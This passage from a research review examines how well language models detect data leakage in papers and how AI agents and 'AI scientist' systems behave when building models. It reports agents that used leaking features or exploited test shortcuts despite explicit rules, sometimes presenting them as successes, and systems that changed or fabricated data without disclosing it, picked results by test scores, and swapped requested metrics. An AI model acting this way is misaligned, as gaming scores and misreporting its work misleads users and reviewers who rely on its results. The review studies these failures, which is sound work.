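The team also read the reasoning behind wrong choices and described seven recurring patterns, but did not count how often each occurred. In one example, the model's reasoning included the fact that captions in the flawed design leaked information, but described the leak as minor. The model chose this design because the leak was "explicitly disclosed", whereas the other design left the procedure unspecified. Disclosing a leak helps readers interpret the score but does not make it any less inflated.

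In another case, a model chose the flawed design because it followed common practice in its field. Common practice can be wrong. For example, several research groups had used the faulty ranking rule for knowledge graphs. Models also repeated the reason stated in a flawed design for its procedure as if it were evidence. Some listed faults in both designs without working out which fault would invalidate the result. Others recalled the original paper incorrectly and chose the design that matched what they had recalled.

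One model criticized the flawed design for leaving failures out of its win-rate calculation when the sound design came first, but praised the same exclusion when the sound design came second.

The models corrected many of these errors when given a more specific request. Ebadian and colleagues took 896 of the harder pairs and told Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one of the two designs contained a planted flaw. Both models became more accurate, and they improved further when the prompt also named the type of flaw. Part of the first improvement may come from the choice of pairs. At least one of three models (these two and a third) had failed each pair before, and a model that failed by bad luck will tend to do better on a second attempt. The choice of pairs is a less likely explanation for the further improvement from naming the type of flaw. That improvement suggests that Varga's instruction,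 which named leakage, gave the six models a useful hint.

### Judging one design at a time

Someone reading a real paper has no sound version to compare it with, so Ebadian and colleagues also asked models to rate each design separately from 0 to 100. They averaged three ratings per design and counted a pair as correct if the sound design had the higher average, so guessing scores 50%. On 1,000 pairs, Opus 5 was right 68.8% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.6%. Every model scored 4 to 19 points lower than in single side-by-side comparisons. The instructions listed leakage and unfair comparisons as problems, so the lower scores can't be due to the prompt omitting them.

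Even these figures overstate how often models flag flaws. Suppose a model gives the sound design 82 points and the flawed one 78. The pair counts as correct, although both scores fall between 70 and 89, the range the rating scale defines as basically solid. Someone who asked only about the flawed design would receive no warning. The published accuracies measure how often the flawed design scored lower than its sound copy, not how often it scored low enough for a reviewer to object.

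Letting models reason more helped in the side-by-side test, with diminishing returns, but the choice of model mattered more. Opus 5 at its lowest reasoning setting matched or beat most other models at their best settings.

### Finding errors in whole papers

In a full paper, a model also has to locate the flaw, which may occupy a few sentences out of hundreds. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tests this on papers that ICML accepted in 2025. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro listed each paper's main claims and then altered the text so that one claim no longer held, which produced 713 altered papers with one planted error each. Five models read the papers and listed up to ten passages in each that might contain an error, with the most important first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error in 39.1% of the papers and ranking it first in 9.0%.

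Those figures cover only errors that survived a filter. Xi and colleagues asked a fresh copy of the model that had planted each error to find it, and they discarded the errors it found. GPT-5 found 53% of its own errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 47%, even though an earlier filter had removed many that looked too easy. Both models had been told that someone had broken one of the paper's claims, which gave them an advantage.

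In the main test, GPT-5 typically listed eight or nine passages per paper, most of them unrelated to the planted error. Xi and colleagues did not check whether these other passages contained real mistakes. A person using the list would have to check every passage on it.

In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also test models on machine-learning papers with planted errors. They argue that language models write fluent reviews but are often not critical enough when a problem is subtle and spread across a paper. Leakage can be such a problem, because a paper may describe its data in one section, the split in another and the surprising score in a third, and a reader must combine them to see the error.

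Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers really make, so Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 published papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found at most 21.1% of them. No more than 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one, although some of the others may have been real mistakes. Models also rarely found the same error again when the team repeated the test eight times. These results date from May 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

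A more recent test, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), found higher detection rates. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93, which suggests that running several systems catches errors that a single system would miss.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions matter for detecting leakage because the decisive fact is often one the researchers did not report. In the civil-war case, for example, the first article did not mention that most of the values in its test set were missing. The gesture paper also left out how its authors split the data. Five of the six models pointed out that it mentioned no split by person or by video,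 but Varga had told them to examine the evaluation protocol. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not mention the gap and stated as fact that the split was random.

High detection rates are of limited use if a model also objects to sound papers. Litvak did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests whether AI reviewers find objective defects and whether they raise false alarms on clean papers, but each of its sets has only 15 papers. The paper also warns that a reviewing tool can inspire false confidence if it detects some types of error much better than others.

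In most of the tests described so far, researchers told the model to look for flaws. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) instead asked for an ordinary review. According to Xi and colleagues, Dycke and Gurevych inserted logical errors into papers and measured how far the reviews' focus shifted towards the soundness of the work. Their paper's title states their conclusion that automatic reviewers "fail to detect faulty reasoning in research papers". Their measure is indirect, because a review could mention the inserted error without focusing more on soundness overall. Still, their result agrees with an earlier study by Liu and Shah, in which models found planted flaws more often when asked to find errors than when asked to write a review.

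The table lists the results that come with a score.

| Study | What the model received | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varga | One paper with a probable leak | Decide whether the procedure is free from leakage | All six models diagnosed the leak |
| Ebadian and colleagues, pairs | Two short designs, one of them flawed | Choose the sounder design in both orders | Opus 5: 77.9% (guessing: 25%) |
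| Ebadian and colleagues, single designs | One short design at a time | Rate its soundness | Opus 5: 68.8% (guessing: 50%) |
| Xi and colleagues | A full paper with a planted error | List up to ten suspect passages | GPT-5: 39.1% |
| Son and colleagues | A published paper with known errors | Find the errors | o3: at most 21.1% |
| Litvak | A psychology paper with planted errors | Find the errors | Best system: 71 of 100 |

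The scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, errors and rules. The gap in scores between choosing from two designs and searching a full paper reflects older models and harder filters as well as a harder task.

### From detection on request to unprompted suspicion

To flag an error without being asked, a model has to look for one, find it and then report it instead of explaining it away. The probability of a correct flag on a flawed paper is therefore

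P(flag) = P(looks) × P(finds, if it looks) × P(reports, if it finds).

When a prompt asks for errors, the model almost always looks for them, so its score is a rough upper limit on how often it would flag the same errors unprompted. GPT-5 scored 39.1% on full papers. If it looked for errors in only half of the papers when nobody asked, and searched those just as well, it would flag about 20%. The "half" is invented, since these studies do not measure how often models look for errors unprompted.

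The last factor can also be well below 1. The model that noticed the caption leak still preferred the leaking design. Better knowledge of leakage would not fix this kind of failure, because the model had already found the error.

A surprising result should increase the first factor, but the studies above were not designed to test this. The designs in *Tampered ML* are plans for experiments, so they contain no results. Varga did use a suspiciously high score, but the prompt would have led the models to look for leakage even if the accuracy had been 75%. A direct test would use two versions of the same paper, one with an ordinary score and one with an implausibly high one. Researchers would ask for a summary of each version and compare how often the model mentioned a possible error.

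These benchmarks also concentrate on errors that a reader can find in the text. Xi and colleagues required every planted error to be detectable from the paper alone, and Ebadian and colleagues applied a similar rule to their designs. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) also describes the errors in SPOT as self-contained. The four civil-war papers would not have qualified, because the evidence was in their code and data. A model that read only the text could not have identified the error, but it could have called the result surprising and asked to see how the authors had prepared the test set. A benchmark that scores only the exact error gives no credit for that response.

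## Agents that select leaking features because they raise the score

An agent that builds a predictor usually chooses inputs by their effect on the score. A leaking input raises the score, so the agent has a reason to keep it and may have no reason to question it. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models select leaking inputs when they build clinical prediction models, and whether instructions or outside feedback stop them.

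### Predicting death in hospital

The task is to predict whether a patient will die during a hospital stay. A prediction helps only if it comes while doctors can still act on it, so Bao and colleagues fixed a prediction time for each dataset. In the main experiment, the prediction time is admission, and a feature counts as available only if the hospital would have it by then.

The main experiment uses synthetic hospital admissions, about 8% of which end in death. Three of the seven input columns are illegitimate features because they leak the outcome: length of stay, procedures, and complications that arose after admission. The length of a stay is known only once the patient has left or died, when there is nothing left to predict. Procedures and complications partly record how the patient's condition developed after admission.

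Bao and colleagues also used two sets of real records. The first contains 430,731 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database from one US hospital. Its prediction time is 24 hours after admission, when early laboratory results are available but later ones are not. The second covers 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals.

Human researchers make the same mistake. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed 92 published models that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of a hospital stay. Of these, 37 used diagnostic codes from the same stay, even though staff finalise those codes only after discharge. MIMIC's documentation warns against this. When Ramadan and colleagues predicted death from the codes alone, the strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

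It can be hard to tell when a fact became available. In the Chinese records, Bao and colleagues treat a diagnosis as available at admission if it is marked "present on admission". Ramadan and colleagues note that under US rules, coders add this mark only after assigning the codes. If Chinese hospitals work similarly, some of the features treated as available at admission may also contain later information. Bao and colleagues list the lack of independent expert review as their main limitation, and it applies to these availability labels too.

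### When a derived feature is available

Agents also combine columns into new ones, so LeakBench needs a rule for derived features. Let *A* be 1 if a feature is available at the prediction time and 0 if it is not. Then

*A*(derived feature) = the minimum of *A* over all its sources.

A derived feature is available (*A* = 1) only if all its sources are. A risk score that combines age (*A* = 1) with length of stay (*A* = 0) has *A* = 0, regardless of its name or how little length of stay contributes. If the agent does not declare a derived feature's sources, the verifier treats the feature as unavailable. This mattered in an early trial, in which a Claude model included a leaking variable in new count features.

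Derived features can hide a leak from a reviewer as well. *AQuA* (2026), which presents a system of trading research agents, describes one agent's feature as a ratio of past trading volume. The feature divided the volume traded so far that day by the volume for the whole day, which included trades that had not yet happened at the time of prediction. A second agent checked the code for this kind of error but approved it, because it considered what the ratio was meant to express instead of which data the code read. The feature then predicted returns far better than comparable features, and a manual audit found the cause.

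The error can be even smaller. *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen* (2026) reports that an agent wrote two features based on the previous week's outcomes. When the prediction fell mid-week, these features could include outcomes from later that week. The researchers found the problem by reading the agent's log and asking the agent to check its work.

### Four versions of the instructions

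In the main experiment, each agent explored the synthetic data by writing and running Python code, then submitted a list of features and a modelling plan. Bao and colleagues counted a run as leaking if the submission included any feature unavailable at admission. The agent's goal was a high AUROC, the measure called AUC so far in this report.

There were four versions of the instructions:

- **No constraint.** The agent should maximise AUROC. The instructions give no prediction time.
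- **Constraint.** The agent must also predict at admission and use no later information.
- **Constraint and warning.** The instructions add that a verifier will check the submission for leakage.
- **Verifier feedback.** The verifier checks the submission, and the agent can revise it.

The table shows how many of ten runs leaked.

| Instructions | DeepSeek-chat, August 2026 | GPT-4o, August 2026 | DeepSeek Flash, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
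|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Constraint | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint and warning | 5 | 0 | not run | not run |
| Verifier feedback | 0 | 0 | not run | not run |

Without a constraint, all four models leaked every time. In September, adding the constraint, a single instruction, eliminated the leaks in both models. With only ten runs, the 95% interval for 0 out of 10 extends up to 31%, and the interval for 10 out of 10 extends down to 69%. These intervals do not overlap, so the constraint clearly had an effect in September, though the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

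In August, the agents often violated the constraint. DeepSeek-chat did so in nine runs and GPT-4o in four. Bao and colleagues no longer have the full logs of those runs, so nobody can check what the agents wrote before choosing features. The providers' interfaces and the test software also changed between the two months, so the difference cannot be attributed to better models alone.

The September result for DeepSeek Flash comes from a second batch of runs. In the first batch, the agent had five steps instead of eight, and many of its answers were unreadable. Among the readable answers, all three without the constraint leaked, and none of the eight with it did. Bao and colleagues chose the second batch as their main result after seeing the first, but the results of the two batches agree.

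Claude Fable 5.1 did not select leaking features in either version it received, with or without the constraint. In the unconstrained runs, it confirmed that the leaking features raised AUROC, then excluded them without being told to, because they would not be available at admission. There were only three runs per version, and the 95% interval for 0 out of 3 extends up to 71%. Fable 5.1 also used a different interface from the other models. Its runs show that an agent can exclude such features without a reminder, but not how often it would.

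### Why the score gives no warning

A leak can change one measure of performance much more than another. On the synthetic task, a simple pipeline had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of about 0.45 with the leaking columns and 0.27 when Bao and colleagues refitted it without them. In the agent runs, AUROC differed by only about 0.06 between leaking and clean models.

Precision is the share of flagged patients who really die. AUPRC averages precision over all the thresholds at which a model could flag patients, from very strict to very lenient. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how the two measures are related. For each patient who died, take the share of survivors with a higher risk score, called the false positive rate (FPR). Then

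AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (share of survivors) × average of (FPR ÷ share of all patients with a higher score).

Both averages include only the patients who died. The division in the second formula gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where few patients have a higher score.

As an invented example, suppose that 800 of 10,000 patients die, and that at some threshold a clean model flags half of them along with 10% of the 9,200 survivors. That gives 400 correct alarms and 920 false ones, a precision of 30%. If a leak reduces the false alarms to 2% of survivors, or 184, precision rises to 68%. At that threshold, 1 − FPR, the quantity that AUROC averages, rises only from 0.90 to 0.98. A leak that mainly cleans up the top of the ranking therefore affects AUPRC much more than AUROC when deaths are rare.

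Bao and colleagues tuned the leak in the synthetic data to match an earlier analysis of real admissions, so the size of the drop on that data is not independent evidence. But they found the same pattern in MIMIC-IV, where leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 and AUROC by 0.07.

A rise of 0.06 or 0.07 in AUROC is larger than the average effect of any leak in Sharma's experiments, but an agent cannot see the rise unless it also fits a model without the leaking features. In a separate test with smaller models, the leaking submissions had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.86, well short of perfect. An AUPRC of 0.45 does not look too good to be true either. Someone who checks for leakage only when a score is implausible would have no reason to check these models.

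Some leaks of this kind do produce suspicious scores. Ramadan and colleagues built models from diagnostic codes alone that had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98, higher than those of published models that used the same database and many more inputs. A reader who knew those earlier results would have had good reason to suspect a leak. In the synthetic task, the evidence of a leak is in what the columns mean and when the hospital records them.

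### The same choice without a language model

Bao and colleagues also gave the task to a simple program that builds a list of features one at a time, always adding the one that raises the validation score most. The program contains no language model and no medical knowledge. It selected all three leaking columns in all ten runs.

Changing the target from AUROC to AUPRC did not help. The program again selected every leaking column in all ten runs, and it selected the first one after 2.6 steps on average, compared with 2.8 under AUROC. A measure that reacts strongly to leakage can help a person comparing two models, but a program that maximises it still gets a higher score for selecting leaking columns.

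The program's choices show that the data and the target are enough to produce the leak, so a language model that makes the same choice need not intend to deceive anyone. Unlike the program, a language model can read the column names and has presumably learned what a length of stay is. Four smaller language models, run on local computers, made little use of this information. Each received the task once in neutral terms and once with pressure to be accurate. All eight submissions leaked, though they often passed the verifier's other checks, such as whether the agent had assessed its predicted probabilities.

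A clear column name may sometimes prompt a language model to leave a leaking column out. The local model Qwen2.5 14B selected leaking columns in three of five runs with the original names. With meaningless or misleading names, it did so in all five runs that produced a usable answer. The simple program, which cannot read names, chose the same columns each time. The direction of these results fits the idea, but five runs are too few to establish a difference.

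### An incomplete objective or a broken rule

A language model might select a leaking feature for three reasons. It may not know that the feature will be unavailable when the model makes predictions, or that this matters. It may know both but not apply that knowledge unless asked. Or it may recognise that the feature breaks a rule and use it anyway. These explanations predict different responses to the rule.

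| Explanation | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot tell which features come too late | Leaks | Still leaks |
| The model can tell, but does not apply the rule unasked | Leaks | Stops leaking |
| The model breaks the rule knowingly | No stated rule to break | Still leaks, despite recognising the conflict |

The September runs of GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash fit the middle row. The constraint did not list the forbidden columns, so both models must have worked out which ones contained later information. Ignorance of what the columns mean therefore cannot explain which ones they chose without the constraint.

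The constraint stated the general rule as well as the prediction time, so it might have taught the models the rule instead of reminding them of it. That seems unlikely for recent models, because all six in Varga's test diagnosed leakage when asked about it. A cleaner experiment would tell the agent only that the hospital will use the model at admission, and let the agent infer that it can't use later information.

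Bao and colleagues describe the unconstrained case as a misspecified objective. The user wants a model that works on new patients but asks only for a high AUROC, and the agent follows the request literally at the expense of its purpose. This does not fully excuse the agent, which could have rejected the length-of-stay column without knowing the exact prediction time. Procedures might be legitimate inputs for a prediction made later in the stay, but the total length of stay is unknown whenever a prediction of death could still help.

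An agent knowingly breaks a rule only if its instructions contain the rule and it recognises that its choice violates it. DeepSeek-chat's nine leaks in August meet the first condition. Without the logs, we cannot tell whether it recognised the conflict or failed to see that a column became available too late to use.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that some agents recognise leakage. The study gave seven agents synthetic prediction tasks whose data contained an optional shortcut. In one task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in both the training set and the public test set, so an agent could average an entity's known answers instead of learning from its features. This raised the public score but could not work on the new entities in a hidden test set.

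With ordinary instructions, the agents submitted solutions that exploited a shortcut in 60.2% of runs. Prasad and colleagues then added a rule against keeping any result that depended on leakage, duplicates or entity overlap, and asked the agents to report the problem. The rate fell only to 54.0%.

The rule had a larger effect on what the agents wrote. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 pairs of runs in which the agent exploited the shortcut both with and without the rule. The share of agents' accounts that questioned whether the method was valid rose from 9.7% without the rule to 26.5%, or about 63 runs, with it. In those runs, the agent still submitted the method despite an instruction not to. In another 36.6%, the agent identified the shortcut but presented it as a success. A language model sorted these accounts into categories, so the percentages are approximate.

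The two studies differ on how well an explicit rule works, possibly because they tested different models and because the rule in LeakBench is easier to follow. In LeakBench, the agent only has to leave out columns whose values become available too late. In *BAITBENCH*, it has to work out why a score improved while it is still instructed to get the best score it can.

If the objective is incomplete, the user can state the missing requirement and expect a capable agent to meet it. But if the agent breaks rules it has recognised, stating them more clearly may change only how it explains what it did.

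### Feedback from a verifier

In the last version of the LeakBench instructions, a verifier checks the agent's plan instead of relying on the agent to notice the problem. The verifier looks up when each chosen feature becomes available and returns a list of defects, which the agent corrects. This repeats until the verifier finds no more defects or the agent runs out of attempts. Bao and colleagues score the result on the test set only after these checks end.

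In August, this reduced leakage to 0 out of 10 for both DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o. The agents did not need to understand much, because the feedback named the offending features. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5 14B therefore varied what the feedback contained, with three runs of each kind:

| Feedback | Runs that removed all leaks | Average AUPRC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None, only another attempt | 0 of 3 | – |
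| Pass or fail | 0 of 3 | – |
| The prediction-time rule, with no features named | 3 of 3 | 0.226 |
| The names of the leaking features | 3 of 3 | 0.261 |

Once the rule was stated, the model dropped the leaking features within one round. In two of the three runs, it also dropped some legitimate features, which explains the lower AUPRC. The bare "fail" did not help, even though it indicated that something was wrong. This suggests that vague suspicion would not have been enough for this model, which also needed to know what to look for. Three runs of one small model cannot show whether the same holds for stronger models.

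Bao and colleagues found that a program could also remove every serious leak without a conversation with the agent, by deleting the features the verifier flagged and refitting the model. It did so in all ten runs. A filter that searched for suspicious column names detected the leak in all ten runs with the original names, but in none after the columns were renamed.

The verifier made no errors on 90 labelled test submissions, but it depends on accurate information about where features come from. When Bao and colleagues gave it a false declaration that listed only clean sources, it passed the leaking feature. It also misses leaks that the agent's code introduces while preparing the data, such as scaling that uses the whole dataset, unless the agent declares the result as a new feature.

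## AI scientist systems tested for leakage and for undisclosed changes to the data

The agents in LeakBench built one prediction model and submitted its inputs for checking. Other systems, which developers call AI scientists, propose an idea, write and run the code, interpret the results and write the paper. If such a system makes an error while preparing the data and leaves it out of the paper, the reader sees only a good score and a plausible account of how the system achieved it.

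### Two systems that write their own papers

Schmidgall and colleagues introduced one such system in *Agent Laboratory* (2025). It divides the work among language-model agents. "PhD" and "Postdoc" agents plan the experiments, engineering agents prepare the data, and a "Professor" agent helps write the report. A person can give feedback, but the system can also run alone. According to *AgentRxiv* (2025), language models also score the code and the paper, and these scores guide revisions.

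Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) built The AI Scientist-v2 at Sakana AI and several universities. The system starts from a broad topic, proposes a hypothesis and works through four stages: a prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and tests of how much each component matters. At each stage it writes many versions of the experiment, and a language model picks the best one to develop further. The system labels a version "buggy" if the code crashes or if a model that inspects the plots finds a fault, such as a missing legend. The label does not depend on the score, so this rule would not stop an experiment that reached perfect accuracy through leakage.

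### A task with a known ceiling

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested both systems for four faults: data leakage, misuse of metrics, a preference for easy benchmarks, and selection of results by their test scores. A revised version, published in *PNAS* in October 2026 (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), includes a new audit of the systems' papers.

The study used an invented task that language models could not have seen in training. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. A rule might require exactly three triangles, a red shape in the fourth position and an even number of squares. For the leakage test, the systems had to design a method that learns the rule from 20,000 labelled sequences, tune it on 5,000 more and report its accuracy on a test set of 10,000.

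To detect leakage, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. The idea came from a proposal by Echenique and He to add noise to data as bait for researchers who search it for spurious findings. Suppose a model gives the answer required by the true rule on a share *r* of the sequences, and a share *n* of the labels is wrong. The model's answer matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so its expected accuracy is

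*r*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*.

A model that has learned the rule perfectly (*r* = 1) therefore scores 1 − *n*, which is 80% with 20% noise and 70% with 30% noise. A legitimate method can do better only by luck, because nothing in a sequence shows whether its label is wrong. On 10,000 test sequences, luck typically moves the score by less than half a percentage point.

Luo and colleagues treated a reported accuracy significantly above this ceiling as evidence of leakage. They also told the systems that the best existing result on the task was 1 − *n* and asked them to beat that result, without mentioning the noise. A system could do this only by luck or through a fault in its evaluation.

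In one run of Agent Laboratory, the training labels were clean but 20% of the test labels were wrong, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% on the test data. The model reached 99.64% on the training data and 79.79% on the test data, so it had learned the rule almost perfectly.

### Scores above the ceiling

Each system completed 20 runs. Six of the 40 reported scores exceeded the ceiling:

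| System | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.00% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 80% | 80.30% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 80% | 100% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 80% | 100% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 70% | 97.48% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 70% | 100% |

Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system had trained on the test data, but both had changed the data they used. Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset in the run that scored 71%. In another run, which scored 66%, it created a synthetic dataset and wrote in its logs that this was for faster training or prototyping. It disclosed neither change in its papers. AI Scientist-v2 used a subsample or made new data in all five of its runs in the table, although its instructions included a script for loading the full dataset. It also sometimes left this out of its papers.

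Using a smaller sample can explain the small excesses but not the large ones. On 500 test sequences, the score typically varies by about two points by chance, so 71% against a ceiling of 70% is unremarkable. But a random subsample of the noisy test set still contains wrong labels. Even with only 50 sequences and 20% noise, the chance of drawing no wrong label is about 1 in 70,000. The scores of 100% therefore probably come from noise-free data that the system generated itself. A perfect score on such data can be correct, but it is not a score on the benchmark, and comparing it with the reference result of 70% or 80% has the same effect as using a broken baseline.

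Three scores of 100% and one of 97.48% were a strong warning sign, because they beat the best known result by 20 to 30 points, while the system's other 16 runs all finished within three points of the ceiling. Luo and colleagues examined whether the systems disclosed the change of data, not whether they doubted the score. A system that suspected an error could have compared the data it used with the data it was given. Luo and colleagues attribute the AI Scientist-v2's behaviour to its internal feedback, which seems to favour quick solutions with high scores and does not enforce the experimental procedure.

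The ceiling test can miss a leak when the model's score without the leak would be low. Nine of Agent Laboratory's runs scored below 60%. A model that would score 55% without a leak would score about 66% if it had memorised a quarter of the test set, which is still below both ceilings. The test was more sensitive for the AI Scientist-v2, because most of its runs finished so close to the ceiling that memorising a quarter of the test labels would have pushed them over it.

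The published summary of Kasirzadeh's talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025) says that these systems peek at test data during training. Both versions of the paper contradict this.

### Choosing results by their test scores

In both systems, however, when a language model decides which experiment to develop or report, it sees the test scores along with the training and validation scores. This is leakage in the broad sense, but Luo and colleagues treat it separately, as post-hoc selection bias.

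To test whether the systems used test scores to choose experiments, Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 research projects and ranked them by their results. In the original sets, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In the altered sets, they reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments from both versions. Each system made 200 choices with each version.

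| System | Experiment, by training and validation scores | Chosen, original test scores | Chosen, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

When The AI Scientist-v2 had to choose one of five experiments, it chose the worst one almost half the time once that experiment had the best test score. Poor training and validation results combined with a very good test score should arouse suspicion, but the selector treated this pattern as a merit. Because the system was required to choose, this result does not show whether it would have flagged the odd scores if someone had asked about them.

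Reporting only the best result would rarely push a score over the noise ceiling. If five equally good models make independent errors, choosing the best one adds about half a point to the reported score with 10,000 test sequences and a little over two points with 500. The gain can be larger when the system compares more experiments.

In principle, developers can prevent this error simply by withholding the test scores until the system has made its choice. This works even if the system would not have suspected a problem.

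### Metrics and benchmarks

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the systems would report whichever metric made their results look better. They defined two versions of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many different colours. Both are equally reasonable for the task. The researchers could lower one metric more than the other by mislabelling 30% of the test sequences with the most shapes or the most colours. For example, a simple model scored 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the colour metric when the errors were in the sequences with the most shapes.

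Agent Laboratory's choice of which metrics to report depended on the order in which the instructions listed them. When the shape metric came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs, even in the ten where the errors were designed to lower it. When the colour metric came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape metric, which the errors favoured in those runs. Three cases are too few to establish selective reporting, and Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence of it.

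In 16 of 40 runs, the AI Scientist-v2 reported neither of the two requested metrics and substituted others, such as F1 or the training loss. This does not necessarily inflate a result, but it leaves out the comparison the user asked for.

In the benchmark test, the systems had to choose four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and were listed under random names in random order. Agent Laboratory chose the first four in the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, which suggests that it paid little attention to what the datasets measured. The AI Scientist-v2 made 18.0% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups when it saw no earlier results, and 47.1% when it saw the best existing score for each dataset.

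Luo and colleagues write in *PNAS* that this pattern is consistent with opportunistic planning. Easy datasets produce higher scores, but their reference scores are also higher and leave less room for improvement, so choosing them is a poor way to produce a large apparent gain. The system may instead have taken a high existing score as a sign of an established benchmark.

All these results are for systems from early 2025 and the models they ran on. Luo and colleagues had to use o3-mini to write the code in the AI Scientist-v2 because the provider had withdrawn the original model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer agents may have quite different failure rates and need separate tests.

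### What the logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues discovered the changes of dataset by reading the code and logs. They then tested whether a language model could do this checking. In the 2025 version, they gave papers from the two systems to Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it about one type of fault at a time, with rules for recognising it. They tested each fault on 200 examples, half of which contained it. The model received either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

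The 2026 version repeated the comparison and added a fifth fault, *dataset fabrication*, which covers replacing, altering, subsampling or inventing data without clear disclosure.

| Version | Material | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Paper alone | 51.4% | 0.48 |
| 2025 | Paper, logs and code | 74.0% | 0.75 |
| 2026 | Paper alone | 53.7% | 0.42 |
| 2026 | Paper, logs and code | 81.5% | 0.81 |

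Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the papers alone were almost useless. In the 2025 figures for leakage, the auditor with only the paper flagged clean studies more often (56%) than leaking ones (47%). With the logs and code, it flagged 83% of the leaking studies and 22% of the clean ones.

Part of this difference comes from how Luo and colleagues made the examples. Neither system had leaked in the narrow sense, so the researchers inserted leaks by editing the code to put the test set into the training data and changing the logs to match. An auditor can find little evidence of a leak in a paper that describes a correct split. The same is true of real studies whose authors do not know about the leak or do not mention it, but some real papers, such as the gesture study, contain evidence of one.

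When leaks are rare, a false-alarm rate of 22% would make most of the auditor's flags wrong. If 100 of 1,000 studies leaked, the auditor with full access would flag 83 of them and 198 of the 900 sound studies, so only about 30% of its flags would be correct. Such flags are useful for deciding which studies a person should examine, but not for rejecting studies automatically. The auditor was also told which fault to look for. Luo and colleagues describe it as a set of guided prompts, which may miss new or subtler errors, not as a general scientific auditor.

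They recommend that journals and conferences require the full logs and code of studies by AI systems. An auditor needs records of the abandoned experiments to see that the reported one was the best of many, and the final code alone would not include them.

### The workshop paper and its overlapping data

Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by the AI Scientist-v2 to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR 2025 workshop that welcomes negative results. Human reviewers gave one of the papers scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 placed it in roughly the top 45% of the 43 submissions.

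The team selected three of about forty ideas that the system had proposed, ran the system several times on each, and picked the best paper for each idea to submit. They did not edit the code, results or text.

The successful paper was about a small neural network that reads a sum such as "3+4" and predicts the answer. During training, the system added a penalty for large changes between the network's representations of neighbouring symbols. The penalty was meant to help the network handle combinations it had not seen before. It did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse, and the system reported this.

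The system described the 200 test expressions as "not seen during training", but its code did not ensure this. The code generated each expression by drawing two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random, and it never checked the test set against the 1,000 training expressions. Each operator allows only 81 expressions. Yamada and colleagues generated such datasets ten times with addition and multiplication and found that, on average, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

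The share of test rows with a copy in the training data was probably much higher. With two operators there are 162 possible expressions. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss a particular one is

(161/162)^1000 ≈ 0.002,

so about 99.8% of test rows should also occur in the training set. The figure of 57% fits a count that includes each distinct expression only once. Two hundred random draws contain about 115 distinct expressions, and 115 divided by 200 is 57.5%. With all four operators, the expected share of copied rows would still be about 95%.

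This train-test contamination undermines the paper's main finding, that the penalty failed, rather than producing a claimed gain. The study was meant to test whether the penalty helps with new combinations, but the network was tested, both with and without the penalty, almost entirely on expressions from its training data. The experiment could have missed a real benefit, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helps with new combinations.

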